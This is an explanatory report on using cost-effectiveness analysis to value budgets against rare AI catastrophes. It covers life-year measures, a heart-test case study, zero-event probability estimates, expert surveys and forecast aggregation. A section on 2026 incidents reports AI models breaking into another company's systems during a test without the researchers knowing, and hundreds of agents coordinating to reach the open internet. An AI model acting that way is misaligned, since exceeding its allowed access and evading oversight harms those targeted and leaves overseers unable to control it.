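# Cost-effectiveness analysis of rare, catastrophic AI harms and the budgets to prevent them

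## What cost-effectiveness analysis does, and why catastrophic AI harm is a hard case

Cost-effectiveness analysis is a way of choosing between uses of money when the result that matters is not money. Health services use it to decide which treatments to buy. A government, a foundation or an AI company can use it to decide which programmes to fund against AI catastrophe, meaning an event in which AI systems, misused by people or acting outside anyone's control, kill a very large number of people. Money spent on one of these programmes cannot be spent on vaccines or another safety project. The value of a programme is difficult to estimate because no such catastrophe has ever happened, and people who have thought hard about it disagree about how likely one is. The organisation still has to decide, and refusing to fund a programme also implies a judgement about what it would have been worth.

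### The basic measures

*Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) defines cost-effectiveness analysis as a comparison of the costs and health effects of two or more options. The health effects are measured in a unit of health, such as years of life. Cost-benefit analysis converts them to money as well, so the analyst can subtract costs from benefits. If a flood wall costs $5 million and prevents deaths and damage worth $8 million, its net benefit is $3 million. A cost-effectiveness analysis of the same wall would report the cost per life-year saved and leave the decision-maker to judge whether that cost is acceptable.

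The number that comes out is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER, which is extra cost divided by extra health:

ICER = (cost with the programme − cost without it) / (health with the programme − health without it)

A treatment that costs £2,000 more than the current one and adds half a year of healthy life has an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) of £4,000 per year. The ratio divides a difference in cost by a difference in health, so the analyst needs a baseline, the harm expected if nobody funds the programme. If the baseline is wrong, the ratio will be wrong even if the analyst costs the programme carefully. The decision-maker then compares the ICER with a threshold, the highest cost per unit of health that they will accept.

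Health economists mostly count health in one of two units, and the two run in opposite directions. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) measures health gained. One year in full health is 1 QALY, being dead is 0, and a year in poorer health usually falls somewhere between, according to how people value that state. Ten years at a weight of 0.8 make 10 × 0.8 = 8 QALYs. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures health lost, and it has two parts:

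DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with disability

Years of life lost equal the number of deaths times the life expectancy remaining at the age of death. Years lived with disability equal the time spent with a condition times a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as being dead). Someone who lives for two years with a condition of weight 0.3, and then dies with 40 years of life expectancy left, accounts for 2 × 0.3 + 40 = 40.6 DALYs.

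QALYs gained and DALYs averted are not interchangeable measures of a treatment's benefit. Turner and colleagues point out that since 2010 DALY weights have covered only the loss of health, while QALY weights also include how an illness affects daily life. This difference matters less for a harm that consists mostly of deaths. The choice of life table still matters, because global DALY estimates use the longest life expectancy on record in any country, while national studies often use the local one.

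Cost-benefit analysis also needs a price for deaths, and the usual one is the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains it with a group of 100,000 people, who each say how much they would pay to cut their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Across the group, that reduction means one fewer expected death. If the average answer were $100, the VSL would be 100,000 × $100 = $10 million. The name is misleading because this figure adds up what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk. It doesn't measure what anyone would pay to save a particular life, or what it would be worth to remove a large risk that threatens the whole group at once.

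Discounting gives future gains and losses less weight than present ones. At a yearly discount rate r, the value of something t years away is multiplied by 1/(1 + r)^t, so at 3.5% a QALY thirty years from now counts for 1/1.035^30, or about 0.36 of a QALY today. Economists broadly accept discounting for costs but disagree about it for health. National guidelines mostly recommend rates for health between 1.5% and 5%, according to Turner and colleagues, and the World Health Organization's 2021 advice is to present the results twice, once with health undiscounted and once with health discounted at 3%. One argument for using the same rate for costs and health is that if health is discounted at a lower rate, a programme can look better the longer it is postponed. Some economists doubt that this makes much practical difference.

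The last basic term is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's size multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 life-years is an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 life-years. Analysts treat this as equal to a certain loss of 10 life-years, an assumption that is stronger than it looks and much harder to defend for a catastrophe.

### A case where the method works

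The purchase of a heart-disease test in England illustrates the whole procedure. The test is an AI tool, but a blood test would have gone through the same steps. Patients with chest pain often have a CT scan of the coronary arteries. About 80% of the scans show no serious narrowing, yet some of those patients later have heart attacks. CaRi-Heart, software from the Oxford company Caristo Diagnostics, uses the same scan to estimate inflammation from changes in the fat around the arteries, and then calculates the patient's risk. *Cost-effectiveness of a novel AI technology to quantify coronary inflammation* (Tsiachristas, Chan and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the National Health Service (NHS) would get for its money. Some of the paper's authors work for Caristo, which is a reason to check the inputs before the result.

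The event rates came from 3,393 patients followed for a median of 7.7 years. They had 706 heart attacks, strokes, cases of heart failure and cardiac deaths in that time. Dividing the number of events by the months the patients lived during follow-up gave the probability of an event in any three-month period. By a rough calculation, that probability is about 0.7% across the whole group.

Next the team needed to know whether the test changes how doctors treat patients. At four NHS hospitals, doctors wrote down a treatment plan for each of 744 patients, then saw the CaRi-Heart result and recorded any changes they would make. They changed the plan for 45% of the patients, mostly by starting a statin (a drug that lowers cholesterol) or raising the dose. Twenty-six randomised trials with 170,000 participants had already measured the effect of statins on cardiac events.

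Tsiachristas and colleagues put these pieces into a simulation of 5,000 patients. Each patient is in one state of health, such as "no obstructive disease" or "heart failure", and can move to another every three months. The simulation runs for 30 years and discounts both costs and health at 3.5%. With the test, there were 129 fewer cardiac deaths and 96 fewer heart attacks. The average patient had 14.09 QALYs instead of 13.88, a gain of 0.21, or about eleven weeks of full health. At £300 per scan, the extra cost per patient was £293 and the ICER was £1,371 per QALY. At £700, the extra cost was £693 and the ICER was £3,244.

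At the time, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) used a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY when it advised the NHS on what to buy. Following a government decision, NICE (2026) has applied a higher range of £25,000 to £35,000 since April 2026 in technology appraisals, which deal mainly with medicines. NICE assessed CaRi-Heart under a separate programme for health technology, and that spring it was still waiting to hear whether the government would extend the new range beyond technology appraisals. CaRi-Heart's cost per QALY is well below both ranges. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*, the increase was the first formal one since NICE began work in 1999, so the range is at least partly a product of politics.

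To test the ICER of £3,244, Tsiachristas and colleagues halved the effect of statins, which raised it to £6,592. They also reran the model with 1,000 sets of inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, and every run came out below £20,000. The more serious doubt is about how the model combines evidence. NICE's *Review decision* (2025) points out that nobody has directly observed patients doing better because they had the test. The model links one study of doctors' decisions to another of statins, and statins may not work equally well in the groups that CaRi-Heart picks out. Doctors in England have also begun to prescribe statins more widely, which reduces the benefit the test can add and may raise the ICER.

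The purchase still went ahead. LBC's *NHS approves AI tool that predicts heart attacks a decade in advance* reported the approval for all patients in England who have a cardiac CT scan after chest pain. It scaled the model up to the 300,000 scans done in a typical year and gave a figure of 7,740 fewer cardiac deaths. Adevărul's *Riscul de infarct poate fi estimat cu până la 10 ani înainte*, a Romanian newspaper report, dates the recommendation to 2 December 2026 and cautions that this reduction is spread over the patients' whole lifetimes. The figure is also a projection that nobody has yet checked against results.

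### What a catastrophe leaves out

Very little of this carries over to AI catastrophe. Tsiachristas and colleagues had 706 events to count, but there are no AI catastrophes to count. A short record without one does little to help an analyst distinguish a serious risk from a negligible one. If the yearly probability were one in fifty, the chance of five years in a row without a catastrophe would still be about 90%. If it were one in a million, five such years would be practically certain.

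The effect of the treatment is also missing. In a statin trial, researchers give one group the drug and another a placebo, then count events in both. They can't test a safety programme this way, because they would need many worlds, half of them with the programme and half without. They can measure intermediate outcomes, such as how often a monitoring system catches an AI model misbehaving in a test, but they have to use judgement to get from those to the probability of a catastrophe. The coronary model has a similar gap between the test and the patient's health, but researchers had measured something on both sides of it.

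Ordinary health economics also relies on repetition, more than people notice. Most of the 5,000 simulated patients gain little or nothing from the test, and a few gain years. The average of 0.21 QALYs is still a sensible guide for a health service, which buys the test for hundreds of thousands of people and so gets a result close to the average. A catastrophe offers no such repetition, because it either happens once or not at all. The standard QALY method assumes that people are risk neutral about years of life, so that one extra year for certain is worth the same to them as a coin toss between two years and none. Turner and colleagues report that studies of such gambles consistently find otherwise. This discrepancy is mostly tolerable when buying heart tests, but the calculation for a catastrophe is entirely about a gamble. The outcome also won't settle whether the money was well spent,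 since a decade without a catastrophe would probably have happened without the programme too, unless the risk was very high.

The coronary model can also end after 30 years, because by then nearly all of the test's effects on these patients have occurred, and no patient can lose more than the rest of one life. An analysis of AI catastrophe involves two periods with no fixed end. The first is the risk window, when the catastrophe could happen and spending could prevent it, and the second is the evaluation horizon, which is how far into the future the analysis counts gains and losses. If the loss includes people who would otherwise have been born later, the horizon has no natural stopping point.

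These gaps would matter less if the answer had room for error. CaRi-Heart costs £3,244 per QALY, and this figure could be six times higher and still be under £20,000. The known uncertainty in the inputs is smaller than that. But two people whose estimates of the probability of a catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred will get costs per life-year that differ by the same factor, and a threshold may well lie between them.

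When NICE lacks the inputs for an analysis, it can wait for more evidence. In March 2023 it turned down CaRi-Heart for routine use because it did not know which treatments would follow a result, whether patients would do better or what the NHS would pay. It asked for research, and less than four years later it approved CaRi-Heart. Someone deciding about AI catastrophe can also wait for better evidence on some points, such as whether a safety technique works in tests, but outcome data would not exist until a catastrophe had happened.

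### A programme to work through

Suppose that a funder can pay $1 billion for a programme against AI catastrophe. Without the programme, there is a probability p that an AI catastrophe kills 82 million people, 1% of humanity, within ten years. Each person killed loses 40 years of life. The programme reduces p by 0.1% of its value, so a p of 10% would fall to 9.99%. These are round figures to keep the arithmetic simple, not forecasts, and p stays a variable because much of the disagreement is about its value.

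To get from these figures to a decision, an analyst first has to estimate p with no past catastrophes to count, then express the deaths in life-years and money, and then work out how much the spending reduces p. This gives a cost per life-year to compare with a threshold. The next step is to decide how large the whole budget should be, what time horizon to use, and whether to count slower AI progress as a cost. The funder must also divide the money between rare catastrophes and the smaller harms that AI causes often. At some point the estimates become too unreliable to support the calculation, and the funder needs another rule for deciding.

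## Estimating the probability of a harm that has never happened

The benefit of the $1 billion programme is proportional to p, the probability that an AI catastrophe kills 82 million people within ten years, because the programme reduces p by one thousandth of its value. The evidence on p consists of a historical record with no such catastrophe, databases of much smaller incidents, the opinions of experts and forecasters, and models that split a catastrophe into steps. None of this measures p directly, and most published estimates are of a somewhat different probability.

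### A record with no events

Suppose a ten-year record contains no catastrophe, and the yearly probability of one, q, was constant. The probability of such a record is (1 − q)^10, which falls to 5% when q is about 26%. The 95% upper bound on q is therefore about 26% a year. This bound excludes very little, because at 26% a year a catastrophe within the next ten years would be 95% likely.

The most obvious way to estimate the probability of a harm, rather than only bound it, fails when the harm has never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025), which proposes a way to analyse AI harms that nobody has seen yet, uses the standard formula, the number of events divided by the years of observation. With no events, both this formula and the matching one for the variance give zero, so an analyst who trusted them would be certain that there is no risk.

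Laplace's rule of succession avoids the zero by assuming that, before the record began, every yearly probability between 0 and 1 was equally plausible. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary years to the record, one of them with a catastrophe, which gives (0 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 8.3% a year. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, puts more weight on probabilities close to 0 or 1. It is equivalent to adding one imaginary year with half a catastrophe, which gives (0 + 0.5)/(10 + 1) = 4.5% a year. Over the next ten years, Laplace's rule implies a 48% chance of at least one catastrophe and the Jeffreys prior a 29% chance. (Compounding 8.3% for ten years would give 58%, but each further year without a catastrophe lowers the estimate.) Statisticians regard both assumptions as reasonable, but the estimates are far apart because, with so little data, they depend mostly on the starting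 assumption.

The analyst also has to choose when the record starts. These are the yearly probabilities for three possible choices:

| Start of the record | Quiet years | 95% upper bound | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Ten years ago | 10 | 26% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| First AI research workshop, 1956 | 70 | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

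The longest record mostly covers decades when no AI program could have killed millions of people, so it is less reassuring than its length suggests. Even the shortest record covers weaker systems than those a funder is worried about. Carpenter and colleagues warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst possible.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is evidence against some extremely high estimates of the risk. If the risk had been 50% a year since the release of ChatGPT, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would have been only about 6%. But ten years without one would be only about three times as likely at a risk of one in a million a year as at 10% a year.

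### Incidents are not a rate

Smaller AI harms are common enough to count. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect news reports of them, and the monthly number of reports has risen. That rise doesn't by itself show that harm has become more probable. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the count depends on how likely people are to report a harm and how much they use AI, as well as how often a given amount of use leads to harm. Estimating that last rate requires a measure of AI use, which the databases don't contain.

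In their framework, the analyst therefore estimates harm and exposure (the opportunities for harm) separately and grades the evidence for each. Tier 1 is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash filings for vehicles. In tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources, with an incident database as the lower bound, since the true harm can't be smaller than what people have already recorded. In tier 3, experts give a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or if the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains, which is the fourth tier. The combined result is only as trustworthy as the weaker estimate.

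Mengesha and colleagues try this on conversations in which American users ask a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two of the 2025 entries summarised huge numbers of cases. The team's tier 2 estimate, built from OpenAI's published percentages and figures on chatbot use, is that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. All conversations of this kind rose from 4 million to 12 million over the same period, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to about 33% even though total harm grew by two thirds. Someone who looked only at the count would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more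 dangerous to use.

The method works less well for deliberate harm, which matters for estimating p because many catastrophe scenarios involve an attacker. It could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't report their failures. Even an analyst who knew the exact rate of small harms would have to guess how quickly frequency falls as the death toll rises, because the extreme tail of the distribution can't be determined from any count of small incidents.

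### Asking AI researchers

The remaining source of estimates is opinion, which depends about as much on how the question is worded as on who answers it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

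The same survey project, AI Impacts, asked again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. About half of the researchers said 10% or more, and about a quarter said at least 25%. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the survey got its addresses.

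It isn't clear whether these answers are too high or too low for p. The question has no deadline, and it covers an AI system taking permanent control without killing anyone. But it excludes a catastrophe that kills 82 million people and leaves the rest of civilisation intact, which is the case the $1 billion programme is meant to prevent.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk* put a slightly different version of the question to the audience of a public event at Harvard University, and the median answer fell between 40% and 60%. People who go to an event about AI risk are presumably more worried than most. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. This range is much narrower than the one among researchers,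 but the 241 answers aren't independent, because the models learned from overlapping text, which probably includes the surveys.

Individual researchers disagree far more than the averages suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), though they don't all refer to the same outcome. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calling 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and adding, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". The 10% figure comes up so often that it may partly be a conventional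 way of saying that something is serious but unlikely.

By the rule that Mengesha and colleagues use, a range like this is a reason to abstain. A funder still has to decide.

### A Delphi study and its definition of catastrophe

A Delphi study questions experts over several rounds. After each round, participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk, held between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030.

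Assuming governments and organisations carry on as they are, the experts gave an average probability of 21.5% to catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% to such harm from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. They gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10%. In a second scenario, with "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell to about 12%. The estimate for misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, fell by 8 percentage points to 9%.

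These percentages are much higher than most people would expect for an event that kills a million people within five years, and the definition explains at least part of this. More than a million deaths counts as catastrophic, but so does a financial loss of more than $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some AI risks already cost more than that every year. An expert could therefore put 20% on a catastrophe while thinking of very expensive cyberattacks that kill no one. Adding the 24 figures together would also be wrong, because one event could belong to several categories. The eighteen larger figures alone would add up to at least 180%.

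Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that asked about roughly 800 million deaths by 2030 produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35%. Estimates for a lower threshold are much higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate forecasts) gave 70%.

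### Do forecasters do better than experts?

Superforecasters were the more worried group in that survey, although they normally give much lower probabilities of extreme outcomes than specialists do. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports forecasts for a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of the world's population, the same death toll as in the $1 billion example. Superforecasters gave 0.25% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050. Biosecurity specialists gave 1.22% and 8%, about five times as much, but there were only 14 of them. The question covers pathogens made with or without AI, so it only partly overlaps with p.

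The best evidence on how such forecasts behave comes from two studies of AI and biology. In the first, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if models were also protected against users who trick them into giving forbidden help and the law required companies selling synthetic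 DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

Most of the participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached it in 2025, so, read literally, the forecast should have risen to 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, later asked 77 experts and superforecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, and their median was again 0.3%. These were different people, and the definition was slightly wider because it also included damage of $1 trillion, but it looks as though we can't simply adopt a conditional forecast once its condition comes true. The answers also varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

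This second study could check its forecasts against a result, which is almost never possible in work on catastrophe. Active Site, a non-profit research group, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks that matter for making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025. The median forecast was that 12% of the first group and 27% of the second would finish all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

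So the forecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests and overestimated how much it would help a novice in the laboratory. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their forecast of an outbreak, nine raised it and 30 didn't change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That change is small given how wrong the forecasters had been, but it may be sensible, because the models in the trial are now old and an attacker need not be a novice.

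This is some reason to give superforecasters more weight than specialists. But it is a single trial, and skill at predicting a result a few months away may not carry over to predicting a catastrophe within ten years, a kind of forecast nobody has ever been able to score.

### Splitting the catastrophe into steps

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that predictions of extinction are not falsifiable. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes her alongside other critics who ask how exactly software would kill everyone. Researchers can partly answer these objections by laying out the chain of events that would lead to the catastrophe and testing some of the links, but not by giving a single probability for the whole catastrophe.

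*Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, proposes basing the estimates on written scenarios. One team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, with the actors, places and sequence of events. In one of the paper's AI scenarios, a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how likely the events are and how much damage they would do. An agency combines these estimates with those for harms that have already happened, publishes the result and starts on another scenario. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already does part of this. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

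The expected yearly loss from each type of catastrophe is its rate multiplied by its average loss, and the analyst adds up these losses across all types. If underwriters estimate that a scenario has a 0.1% yearly rate and would kill 1 million people on average, it adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much expected loss an analyst would miss without the stories. An analyst with a 30% chance of noticing this scenario without them would underestimate the loss by 70% of 1,000, or 700 deaths a year, on average.

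The calculation assumes that the underwriters are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors, which make the estimate less precise, and separately consider underwriters who are so anxious that they overstate both the probability and the damage. But until the catastrophe happens, nobody can check the underwriters' figures against a real case. People also tend to find a vivid, detailed story more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. And there will still be catastrophes that nobody has imagined.

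A causal risk model estimates the probability of each step leading to a harm. The non-profit SaferAI has developed the most detailed version for AI, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The analyst chooses a set of scenarios, breaks each into steps, and uses case studies and data on past attacks to estimate the risk with little or no AI. The analyst then chooses indicators of what AI adds, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. Experts translate a score into changes in the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step and the damage. A computer then draws thousands of random combinations from the experts' ranges to get a distribution for the overall risk. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*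 (2026), language models simulated some of the experts who translated the scores.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a group seriously tries to cause a pandemic with AI within ten years. If it tries, it has a 20% chance of getting a workable design, then a 20% chance of producing the pathogen and a 50% chance of releasing it effectively, and there is a 10% chance that the release kills 82 million people. Multiplying the five numbers gives 0.1%. An expert could easily underestimate each of them by a factor of two without noticing, and the correct answer would then be 3.2%, which is 32 times higher.

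Multiplying the average probabilities of the steps can underestimate the chance of a harm when the steps depend on one another. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, AI is very capable and each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, while in the other each has a 10% chance. The average for every step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 0.5^5, or about 3%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9^5 and 0.1^5, which is about 30%. Analysts can avoid this error by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded, but experts find such questions hard.

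Long chains of steps appeal to sceptics because a single failure can stop the whole attempt. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also trained in microbiology, told Scripps News that if one piece of the process of building a virus is out of place, "the whole thing collapses". This is a good argument about one attempt along one route, but the risk grows with the number of attempts. If 100 independent attempts each have a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is almost 10%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI risk may consist of a family of interacting scenarios, and warns that a numerical score can suggest more precision than the evidence allows.

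Nuclear engineers use similar methods. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to its causes, and an event tree works forwards from an initial failure to its possible outcomes. But pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and most of the steps towards an AI catastrophe have no such data. SaferAI's method is easier to apply to cyberattacks because they happen all the time. For a catastrophe, nearly every step of the estimate still depends on expert opinion, though experts can disagree about a particular step instead of the catastrophe as a whole.

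### What the incidents of 2026 add

There is now some evidence for a few of those steps. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. The researchers running the test hadn't known. According to Insider.gr's reprint of a Bloomberg column, other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, and OpenAI and the independent research group METR described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. The L.A. Times puts the number at 700.

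Before that summer, a sceptic could give a low probability to AI agents acting together against a real target without their developers noticing. That position is now hard to defend, so a causal model should give these steps higher probabilities.

How much this raises p depends on how surprising the incidents were. Suppose a funder starts at 1% and thinks such incidents were three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Multiplying the odds by three gives about 2.9%. But someone who always expected agents to misbehave in tests, long before they could do serious damage, would use a factor close to one and barely change their estimate. The two disagree because of what they believed beforehand, and more detail about the incidents may not resolve that. Incidents can also lower later risk if people respond to them. By mid-September the head of Anthropic had called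 for slower development, and the head of OpenAI had told his staff he was open to it.

An analyst can't calculate a rate from the incidents without knowing how many comparable tests the developers ran, including those where nobody looked closely enough to find a problem. Seven hundred agents in one attack count as one event because they acted together. The disclosures that followed OpenAI's may be due as much to closer checking as to worse behaviour, which is the reporting problem that Mengesha and colleagues describe.

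Even with a good estimate of the incident rate, the analyst also needs the probability that such an incident leads to mass death. At ten incidents a year, the yearly risk is 0.01% if each incident has a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, and 1% if the chance is one in 1,000. The incidents of 2026 were intrusions into computer systems, so they provide almost no evidence about which chance is closer to the truth.

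### Combining forecasts that disagree

The funder still needs a number, or at least a few, from people who disagree. Suppose that five forecasters give p as 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The mean is 5.3% and the median is 1%. A third method converts each probability to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back. This is the geometric mean of odds, and here it gives 1.4%. The table shows what happens when one forecaster changes their mind:

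| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 20% | 5.3% | 1% | 1.4% |
| The highest becomes 90% | 19.3% | 1% | 2.9% |
| The lowest becomes 0.001% | 5.3% | 1% | 0.6% |

The argument for using the mean is that it fits expected value. If the funder believes that one of the five forecasters is right and has no idea which, there is a one in five chance that p is 20%, a one in five chance that it is 5%, and so on. The overall probability of a catastrophe is then the mean. But the mean depends heavily on one forecaster. Without the one who said 20%, it would be about 1.7%.

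Taking the median of a panel's estimates limits the effect of a careless or eccentric answer, because the median doesn't depend on how far the extreme answers are from the rest. But it also limits the effect of a well-founded high estimate, which may be the most important information the panel provides in a decision about catastrophe.

The geometric mean of odds gives about the same weight to a disagreement between 0.1% and 1% as to one between 1% and 10%, which seems right for small probabilities. It also handles new evidence consistently. If every forecaster triples their odds after the incidents of 2026, the combined odds triple too. With the arithmetic mean, the order of the steps matters, so updating the average gives 14.4%, while averaging the updated forecasts gives 12.2%. The weakness of the geometric mean is that a single forecast of 0% makes the combined result zero, whatever the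 other forecasts are.

The mean is the natural choice for calculating expected value if the funder finds the forecasters equally believable, but often that won't be true. The trial with the novices is a reason to give more weight to forecasters with a track record, and no formula can correct for a panel made up mostly of worried people or mostly of relaxed ones. In real data from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the mean was almost twice the median, so a funder who used one instead of the other would change the programme's apparent value by nearly as much.

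The evidence does not support a single value of p. Superforecasters put an engineered pandemic of the relevant size at 0.25% by 2030, and Hubinger puts a far worse outcome at more than 10% within a decade. The funder can work through the remaining steps with p set to 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and see whether the decision about the $1 billion changes.

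## Expressing the harm in life-years and money

The funder now has three values of p and next needs the size of the loss if the catastrophe happens, first in life-years and then in dollars. Calculating this is easier than estimating p, but it requires choices about what to value, and one of those choices can change the result more than twentyfold.

### From deaths to life-years

The DALY calculation works the same way for a catastrophe as for a disease. Suppose terrorists use an AI model to make a nerve agent that kills 1,000 people, who each had 40 years left to live, and leaves 5,000 survivors with a condition that has a disability weight of 0.2 and lasts ten years. The deaths account for 1,000 × 40 = 40,000 DALYs and the injuries for 5,000 × 0.2 × 10 = 10,000, so the total is 50,000.

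Injuries make up a fifth of that total, but they would probably matter much less in the $1 billion example. The 82 million deaths come to about 3.3 billion life-years. If four survivors fell ill for every person who died, and each was ill for two years at a disability weight of 0.1, their illness would add 66 million DALYs, or about 2% more. If everyone now alive died, there would be no injured survivors.

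| Deaths | Life-years lost, at 40 each | The same, discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 23,000 |
| 82 million | 3.3 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 8.2 billion (everyone) | 328 billion | 190 billion |

The last column is lower because 40 years of life, discounted at 3% a year, count as about 23. The Global Burden of Disease study, which sets the standard disability weights, stopped discounting in its 2010 edition, but economic evaluations often still discount future life-years.

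Forty years is a round figure. In a real analysis, one would estimate the victims' ages and look up the remaining life expectancy at each age. Turner and colleagues warn against the shortcut of subtracting a victim's age from life expectancy at birth. In a country where life expectancy at birth is 75, the shortcut counts no years lost when a 75-year-old dies, although someone that age would probably have lived another decade or so. If the average from the global life table were 55 years instead of 40, the loss from 82 million deaths would be 4.5 billion life-years.

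An analyst using QALYs would get a smaller number, because most people are not in full health for their whole lives. Turner and colleagues cite a study from England in which a newborn boy could expect 79.7 years of life but only 68.2 QALYs. For a girl the figures were 83.3 and 68.2.

These figures all assume that the rest of the world carries on as before. After 82 million deaths, hospitals and food supplies might fail in some places, and the resulting deaths would belong in the count too. The table also leaves out people who would otherwise have been born later. Whether to include them depends on the time horizon.

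### Disability weights and psychological injury

Disability weights began as the judgements of small groups of health professionals. Since 2010, the Global Burden of Disease study has taken them from surveys of the general public. Respondents read about two imaginary people with different health problems and choose the one they consider healthier. Researchers turn these answers into a scale, placing two conditions far apart if nearly everyone agrees about which is worse. The first round used household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, plus a web survey. The answers were similar across these countries, although many researchers had expected them to differ.

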